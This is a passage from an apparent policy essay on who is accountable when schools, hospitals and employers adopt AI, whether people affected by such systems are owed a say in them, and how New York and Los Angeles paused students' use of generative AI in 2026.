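It also covers only generative AI designed and marketed mainly for education, and it excludes general-purpose products such as search engines. Even if Google signed, the AI summaries that Los Angeles blocked would probably fall outside it. A vendor can leave with 60 days' notice, though terms already in a district's contract would normally last until the contract ends.

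The standard would do little for the student accused of cheating. The academy will teach educators not to let AI make disciplinary decisions automatically, but the standard places no duties on school districts. The decision in her case also wasn't automatic, because her teacher made it after reading the score. If the vendor had signed, the district could ask for the vendor's published account of the detector's known weaknesses, which might help her appeal.

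Districts have been able to request the terms of Microsoft's agreement with teachers unions since November 1 (Merod, 2026, *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft*). By early December, about two dozen had expressed interest, a Microsoft executive told Keierleber. The country has roughly 13,000 districts, but one month is too short to judge take-up. Anthropic signed a similar agreement on November 10, and its terms apply to the company's existing contracts with school districts (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*). This matters because many districts would never ask for the terms.

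Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for the city's pause on AI, told Keierleber that the standard was "a giant nothingburger" that did not address AI's effects on learning and well-being. She is right that most of it concerns data, although it also bans chatbots designed to make students emotionally attached to them. The data terms are still worth having, since many districts could not have negotiated them alone. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, also considers them insufficient, and Education Week reports that she will keep pressing for federal and state standards.

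### Is anybody accountable?

Ordinary law and politics already reach many cases in which institutional AI does harm, so critics who say that nobody is accountable for it overstate the problem. If an AI scribe mistakenly adds aspirin to a patient's instructions, her physician signs the note, and she has a serious bleed, she can sue the physician and often the hospital. Her lawyers can demand the records and question the people involved under oath.

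A malpractice lawsuit works best when the injury is serious and its cause is clear. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha (2024) found so few court decisions on injuries from medical AI that they studied 51 cases about software in general. A patient may never learn that a sepsis model failed to flag her, and even if she does, she would have to prove that an earlier warning would have changed the outcome. If a clinic records someone's conversation without asking, that person has no physical injury, so malpractice law does not help.

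Employment law protects some workers well. An employee who loses her job because of a biased score can sue her employer, and a union can challenge the dismissal under its contract. But most American private employers can dismiss people for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory, including an inaccurate score. Job applicants generally have 180 or 300 days to file a complaint with the EEOC, depending on the state, and someone who doesn't know that software rejected her is unlikely to file in time.

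An elected school board can question its staff in public and overrule them. Parents in Los Angeles got AI summaries turned off within days of speaking to a board committee. Boards respond best when many voters share a concern, and one student's zero in history is unlikely to change many votes. Patients of private hospitals and employees of private firms do not elect the people in charge.

The people these routes don't help tend to have a loss too small to justify a lawyer's fee, or no way of knowing that software caused it. It would help them if the institution were responsible for an AI system as it is for its own staff. A school district could not then turn a family away by blaming the vendor. It would have to investigate and correct any mistake, and it would be up to the district to recover its costs from the vendor if the product was at fault.

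If school districts had to answer for harm the software does, a small district would take on risks it cannot assess, and might give up a useful product because of them. But it can ask questions before it signs and bargain over the contract, which a 15-year-old student cannot do. For this to work, the district would need an indemnity from the vendor without a low cap, a right to information about errors, and a record of what the software showed the teacher.

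## Whether institutions may impose AI, and what a collective say adds

Lawsuits and complaints mostly help people whom a system has already harmed. But someone can object to an AI system that harms nobody, on the ground that the people subject to it had no say. The objection has four premises:

1. When a system significantly affects people, they have a claim to refuse it, or to an adequate substitute for refusing.
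2. The AI systems that schools, hospitals and employers buy significantly affect the people subject to them.
3. Those people cannot refuse the system, or leave the institution, at reasonable cost.
4. They have no adequate substitute.

If all four are true, the institution wrongs these people even when the tool works. A substitute for refusal would have to protect people about as well. It might be a vote on whether to buy the system, or a manager who can overturn the system's decisions.

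### Why people might have such a claim

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if he never does. Pettit called this domination. His standard example is a slave with a kind master, where the slave can do as he likes only while the master stays in a good mood. In his view, power does not dominate people if they can contest how others use it and force its holders to take their interests into account.

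This explains how a tool that works could still wrong someone. If an employer could start scoring a worker's keystrokes tomorrow without asking anyone, she is already in its power, whether or not the scores would be accurate. The comparison with slavery is limited because she can resign and has some legal protection. The argument is stronger against a private employer whose workers have no union than against a school board that meets in public and faces elections, because the board has less arbitrary power.

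In a 2007 article, Robert Goodin defended a different idea, the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. He showed that nobody can list the people a decision will affect until they know what the decision is, so a group that wanted to leave nobody out would have to give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. He also considered alternatives, such as limiting what a group may do to outsiders. The word "significantly" in the first premise shortens the list of people, but nobody has said exactly where the threshold lies.

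Robert Nozick had already offered a counterexample in 1974. If four men propose to the same woman, her choice greatly affects all of them, but none of them gets a vote on it. An employer could similarly argue that it may spend its own money on whatever software it likes. That seems right for accounting software but less convincing for a program that schedules a worker's breaks, because the employer is then deciding what the worker will do, whereas the woman in Nozick's example gives the men no orders.

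Pettit wants people to be able to check power, and Goodin wants them to have a vote, which they may lose. Neither gives each person a veto, so their work supports the first premise only if a substitute for refusal can be enough.

### A textbook, a scanner, a sprinkler and an AI tutor

Students and patients do not individually choose their school's textbooks, their hospital's scanner or the building's sprinklers, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs them. A good argument against imposed AI should not also apply to these things.

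| | Does it significantly affect people? | Can they refuse it? | Do they have a substitute for refusing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Yes, it shapes a year of lessons | Rarely | Yes, a school board usually adopts it in public and parents can read it |
| Hospital scanner | Yes, it can find or miss a tumour | Yes, a patient can decline the scan | Less necessary, though regulators also check the machine |
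| Sprinkler system | Only in a fire | No | Yes, public fire codes and inspections |
| AI tutor | Sometimes | Usually not | Often a weak one |

The sprinkler example shows why the first premise has to allow substitutes. A student who dislikes sprinklers has no claim to a classroom without them, because a fire there would endanger everyone else. But she can reasonably expect that a public body has set the rules and that somebody inspects the pipes.

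Even with books, people sometimes have a right to refuse. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the US Supreme Court ordered a Maryland school district, while the lawsuit continued, to let parents with religious objections withdraw their children from lessons that used certain storybooks. This right is narrow and does not cover a parent who just finds a maths textbook dull.

The premise that AI systems significantly affect people is true of some products and false of others. In the two-year Tennessee trial, most students hardly used the AI tutor, so the textbook probably affected them more. A program that rejects job applicants or sends an armed officer towards a teenager clearly has a significant effect. People's ability to refuse also varies. A Californian who can turn down an AI scribe and get the same care has no complaint under this argument, but most students with an AI tutor have no option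 that would pass the five tests of a real opt-out.

The AI tutor differs most from the textbook in the last column. The same school board may have approved both at the same meeting, so it is not obvious why its vote should be enough for one but not the other.

### Institutions always choose for people

Defenders of institutional adoption can argue that institutions already make many choices on people's behalf. Schools choose the curriculum, the timetable and the lunch menu. Hospitals choose which drugs to stock, and employers choose the machinery. If each person could refuse each choice, a school with 1,000 students could not agree on when to start the day. People also benefit from leaving these choices to institutions, since few patients want to compare scanners before having a scan. On this view, AI is another piece of equipment, and institutions should choose it as they choose the rest,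 with care and expert advice.

One can reply that AI products differ from ordinary equipment in three ways. The vendor can change them after the purchase, as Google did when it added Gemini to Classroom, so students may now be using something quite different from what the board approved. AI products also often collect data about the people subject to them and send it to a company. Finally, they are hard to inspect. A parent can read a history textbook in a weekend, but could chat with an AI tutor for a month without learning what it will tell another child.

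The reply does not apply to every product. A program that never changes, runs on the school's own computers and keeps no records is much like a textbook. A modern hospital scanner also gets software updates and stores images of patients, and most patients do not understand how it works.

A human teacher is a harder case for critics of imposed AI because she shares features they object to. The student cannot choose her, and she affects the student more than most software does. She changes her lessons without asking the board and learns a lot about the student, and nobody can directly inspect how she makes decisions. If these features made imposition wrong, schools would wrong students by assigning them teachers. The important difference seems to be that a parent can ask the teacher to explain herself and the principal can tell her to stop. What she knows about a student also mostly stays in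 the school, and her mistakes affect perhaps 100 students, whereas an error in an AI tutor may affect every student in the district on the same day.

The reply shows that a single vote before the purchase, which works well for a textbook, is too weak a substitute for individual choice when the product keeps changing, but not that each student must be able to refuse an AI tutor. A district could strengthen the process by voting again on major new features, limiting the data the vendor gets, and giving someone the power to switch the tutor off.

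If an institution has bought a good tool without giving anyone a say, removing the tool is not the obvious remedy. Patients would gain little if a hospital switched off an accurate sepsis model because it had not asked them first. They would gain more if the hospital kept the model running and gave them or their representatives a real part in deciding how to use it.

### Who gets a say, and when

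Collective decisions are the most promising substitute for individual consent because they can cover systems that nobody can refuse alone, such as cameras in a corridor. Several kinds of collective decision already exist.

| Arrangement | Who has a say | When | Can they block the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German works council | Representatives whom employees elect | Before the employer introduces or changes it | Yes, if it can monitor staff, until a conciliation board decides |
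| Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act | Nobody, since workers only receive information | Before first use | No |
| American union contract | The union | When it negotiates, and before changes to working conditions | Only if the contract allows it |
| School board | Members whom voters usually elect | At purchase and renewal | The board can, families cannot |
| Patient panel | Patients whom the hospital selects | When the hospital asks them | No |

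Staff in a German workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council. An employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that monitors behaviour or performance, and courts apply this to any technology that could monitor staff, even if the employer doesn't plan to use it that way. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. Since 2021 the law has treated outside expertise as necessary when a council has to assess AI, and the employer pays for that expertise, which removes much of the difficulty of inspecting AI.

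Fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have a works council. Where there is one, its veto protects workers from surveillance but does not cover every way AI could change their jobs. In 2024 a works council asked Hamburg's labour court to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts. The court refused because the employer could not see what staff did in those accounts and so could not use ChatGPT to monitor them.

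Under Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act, an employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk AI system on them, but the article does not require it to ask what they think. This duty, like most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems at work, now starts in December 2027. It does not replace stronger national rights, so a German works council keeps its veto. Workers without a council or a union will learn about the system in time to object but get no new power to stop it.

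American employers generally have to bargain with a union before they change working conditions, but they can usually go ahead if the talks reach a genuine deadlock. A contract clause protects workers more reliably. In *Testimony of Sara Steffens*, a long-time union official told a House subcommittee that unions have won clauses that require disclosure, human review of automated decisions, and limits on layoffs. She also pointed out that a union steward can take a complaint about a new system to management the same day. Screenwriters won something closer to an opt-out in their 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios, which forbids companies to require writers to use AI. A collective agreement can therefore also give each person a choice. But only about 10% of American workers belong to a union, and no federal law requires employers to tell the rest that they are being monitored.

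A school board can refuse any contract that comes before it, but many cheap or free tools never reach the board. Families can speak at board meetings and vote at the next election. Patients usually have less influence. Massachusetts has required its hospitals to have patient and family advisory councils since 2010, but a hospital can ignore their advice.

Even an advisory panel can correct a hospital's guesses about what people want. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) asked two citizens' juries in England, with 36 members in total, about AI. The jurors valued accuracy over explanations for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for hiring and criminal justice. A hospital that assumed every patient wanted an explanation might therefore choose a less accurate system for diagnosing strokes than its patients would.

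### What a say achieves

The best figures on union contracts come from Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist at Columbia University, surveyed 1,634 American union members in January and February 2025. About 38% said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance, and 42% did not know whether it had any.

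Most members who reported provisions had only one or two. The most common was a right to notice before the employer introduces a tool, which 23% reported. Some 18% reported a right to an explanation of how the employer would use the data, and 12% reported a right to correct the data.

Members with such provisions were more likely to say that they understood the tools and had a meaningful say in how their employer used technology. The clauses may have worked, or workers who already knew more about their workplace may have been more likely to know what was in their contract. Of all members, 38% agreed that they had meaningful input and 34% disagreed, though the most common single answer was "strongly disagree". About a quarter understood how the tools affected their jobs but did not think they had any influence over the tools. This is a reason not to expect much from Article 26(7) alone, since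 knowing about a system is a poor substitute for refusing it.

Unions that invited members to bargaining sessions, or prepared to strike, were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a provision, even when Hertel-Fernandez compared similar sectors and workers. But the industries with the most monitoring did not have the most provisions, and education was among the sectors where members reported the fewest.

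Giving workers a stronger say does not seem to do employers serious harm. Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer (2022) reviewed research on codetermination, the European system of works councils and worker seats on company boards. They found that it had small positive effects or none on outcomes such as productivity, wages and job security, though little of the research concerned AI. This should reassure employers who fear a veto, but it also suggests that a veto is unlikely to transform working life.

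There is less evidence from public services. In *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (2025), Saxena, Chambers and colleagues see growing agreement that the public should help design government AI, but limited evidence that this leads to more responsible systems. They warn of "pseudo-participation", in which an agency consults people only for show. One of their more encouraging examples is local laws on police surveillance technology, which at least 20 American jurisdictions had passed by 2021. Saxena and colleagues report that these laws slowed police purchases and brought community leaders into the evaluations. This shows that giving people a say can change what an institution buys, though slower purchases are not always better.

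Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) went further by letting people build the system. An American food charity's donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each helped create a model of how to share out donations, and the final program combined their views. The researchers found that this made both the process and the distribution fairer. The method took several sessions with each person, which would be hard to repeat with every parent in a school district.

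Participation can also favour people who have time to take part. In 2017 Boston's school district used an algorithm to set new start times for most of its schools. The plan would have shared the popular times more evenly between racial groups, but many young children would have started school much earlier. Parents protested, and the district dropped the plan within weeks. Their objections were reasonable, but dropping the plan kept a timetable that was worse for families with less influence.

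### How New York and Los Angeles paused student AI

On September 2, 2026, the two largest American school districts both announced a one-year pause on students' use of generative AI. Both had blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022, but were moving towards allowing it by August 2023, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

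Parents in New York campaigned for about a year. Keierleber reports that Kelly Clancy, one of the organisers, became alarmed when her fourth-grade son told her that AI-powered reading assessments were replacing physical books in his classroom. Campaigners asked Zohran Mamdani, then mayor-elect, for a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI that would also stop new contracts for AI products (Haimson, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*).

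In March 2026 New York City's schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, published traffic-light guidance on AI. It forbade staff to use AI to decide grades or discipline but gave most student use a yellow light, which left the decision to teachers. The New York City Department of Education (2026) quoted a member of its data privacy working group who was pleased that the department had "partnered with parents and communities" on the guidance, but many other parents disliked the result.

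In April protesters took a petition with more than 2,200 signatures to City Hall and reminded Mamdani that he controls the schools, according to Bamberger's *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*. GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) reports that in June, 29 of the 51 city council members told Mamdani that the guidance had not sufficiently engaged parents and teachers. Samuels admitted that the draft had "missed the mark" and told principals to stop buying software until he had revised it.

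The department had consulted some parents, but a few people on a working group could not represent a system with about 900,000 students. The campaigners succeeded because they could pressure an elected mayor who could overrule the department.

#### What each pause covers

New York's pause covers nearly 600,000 children from preschool through eighth grade, when most students are 13 or 14. It makes exceptions for students with disabilities who need assistive technology, students learning English, and career programs such as computer science (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Up to 50,000 high school students can join supervised pilots of five products. One of these, Edia, coaches students through maths problems for at most 20 minutes a week. Students in all grades are barred from using companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner.

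Teachers can still plan lessons with AI but cannot use it to grade work, decide who moves up a year, or counsel a student in crisis (Hidalgo, *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, 2026). A rule that applied only to students' use of AI would not have covered teachers' use of it for these three tasks.

The city also said it would disable the AI in more than 38 products. An adviser to the mayor said schools would drop any product whose AI they could not turn off (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). This rule is a collective version of the individual right to refuse, but applying it to a product that everyone uses is disruptive. New York would have to drop Google Search for younger students unless it found a way to hide the AI summaries.

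Los Angeles went further and blocked generative AI on district devices for students of all ages. Until then, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after taking a course on responsible use and reviewing the district's policy, according to Merod's *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (2026).

Parents in the group Schools Beyond Screens had pushed for limits there too, but the decision was less open than New York's. On September 1, the local news site LAist published *How will LAUSD students use AI?* (Dale, 2026), which told families how they could help decide the district's policy. The next day, the district's new AI committee held its first meeting, and officials announced that software was already blocking the tools. Parents who had come to ask for a ban rewrote their speeches to say thank you. The announcement surprised the school board as well as parents, LAist's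 *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026) reports.

The district imposed the ban much as districts impose AI, and parents who supported the old policy had no better chance to object than parents who had opposed it.

#### Policies for other districts

Campaigners now want to turn these one-year pauses into lasting rules. Parabola Center and its partners have written a model policy under which a school district could approve an AI product for students only with independent evidence that it is safe, protects privacy and helps them learn. The policy followed an April 2026 statement in which more than 250 experts and organisations called for a five-year pause. The standard would be hard to meet soon because there are few good studies of AI in American schools. Supporters may see that as a reason to wait, but researchers cannot do those studies unless some schools use the products.

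The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* relies on bargaining as well. The union, which has 117,000 members, gives its local branches a sample demand to negotiate, resolutions that a school board could adopt, and a letter requesting a list of every AI program the district uses or plans to use. The letter could be useful even to people who like AI, since New York officials have admitted they have little hard data on how much of it their schools use (Chalkbeat, *NYC's new school AI ban explained*, 2026). The toolkit and the model policy are both meant to settle the question before a district buys anything, whereas the contract standard that Microsoft and Anthropic signed is designed for schools that will use AI and regulates the terms.

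### Objections to the pauses

Julie Samuels, who runs the technology industry group Tech:NYC, praised the mayor for listening to all sides but asked New York to give high school students more than an hour of AI a week. She also thinks younger students can learn to use it safely with strong guardrails. Justin Spelhaug of Microsoft told Keierleber that AI is "a pretty valuable tool" when it helps students explore their learning materials more deeply. In Los Angeles, education experts and students were divided over the restrictions, according to EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026).

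Mamdani said he had not seen a study that showed benefits for elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. He was nearly right about tools that students use themselves. In the Tennessee middle school trials, students gained from a maths platform, but its AI added little clear benefit. Still, New York is running its pilots only in high schools, so it will learn little about how younger students might do with a carefully chosen tool.

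Vendors had more practical complaints. Chalkbeat spent more than a month getting the list of 38 products and then contacted every company on it. Several insisted that their products contained no AI of the prohibited kind and said they did not know why they were on the list. The list even included a chatbot that the education department had built (*NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools*, 2026). A handful of companies had already switched off their AI features and been allowed to continue. The city should be able to tell vendors why it barred their products, since it wants explanations from them.

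Michael Mulgrew, the president of New York's teachers' union, wanted the city to start with its purchasing decisions. He said in ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026) that schools and individual teachers should not have to work out after a purchase whether the product fits the policy.

The pauses also take a choice away from students who want the tools. A 14-year-old in Los Angeles, for example, might have taken the required course and used an approved chatbot to review algebra because nobody at home could help her. The ban significantly affects her, and she can't refuse it. She also had no vote, since students her age can't elect the board, which didn't make the decision anyway. By the four premises, she has much the same complaint as a student whose school makes her use an AI tutor.

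A student who objects to a ban on AI on school devices usually has a weaker complaint, in one respect, than a student who objects to a compulsory AI tutor. The ban collects no data about her and she can still use a chatbot on her own phone or laptop, whereas the other student cannot avoid the tutor. But that freedom is of little use if the school's laptop is her only computer, so the students who lose most from a ban may be those whose families cannot afford another.

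A district could avoid part of this conflict by making an AI tutor optional: one student could use it while another works from a book. When individuals can't opt out of a system, some people will still be outvoted. New York has at least given students seats on the coalition that will review its pause and recommend what should follow.
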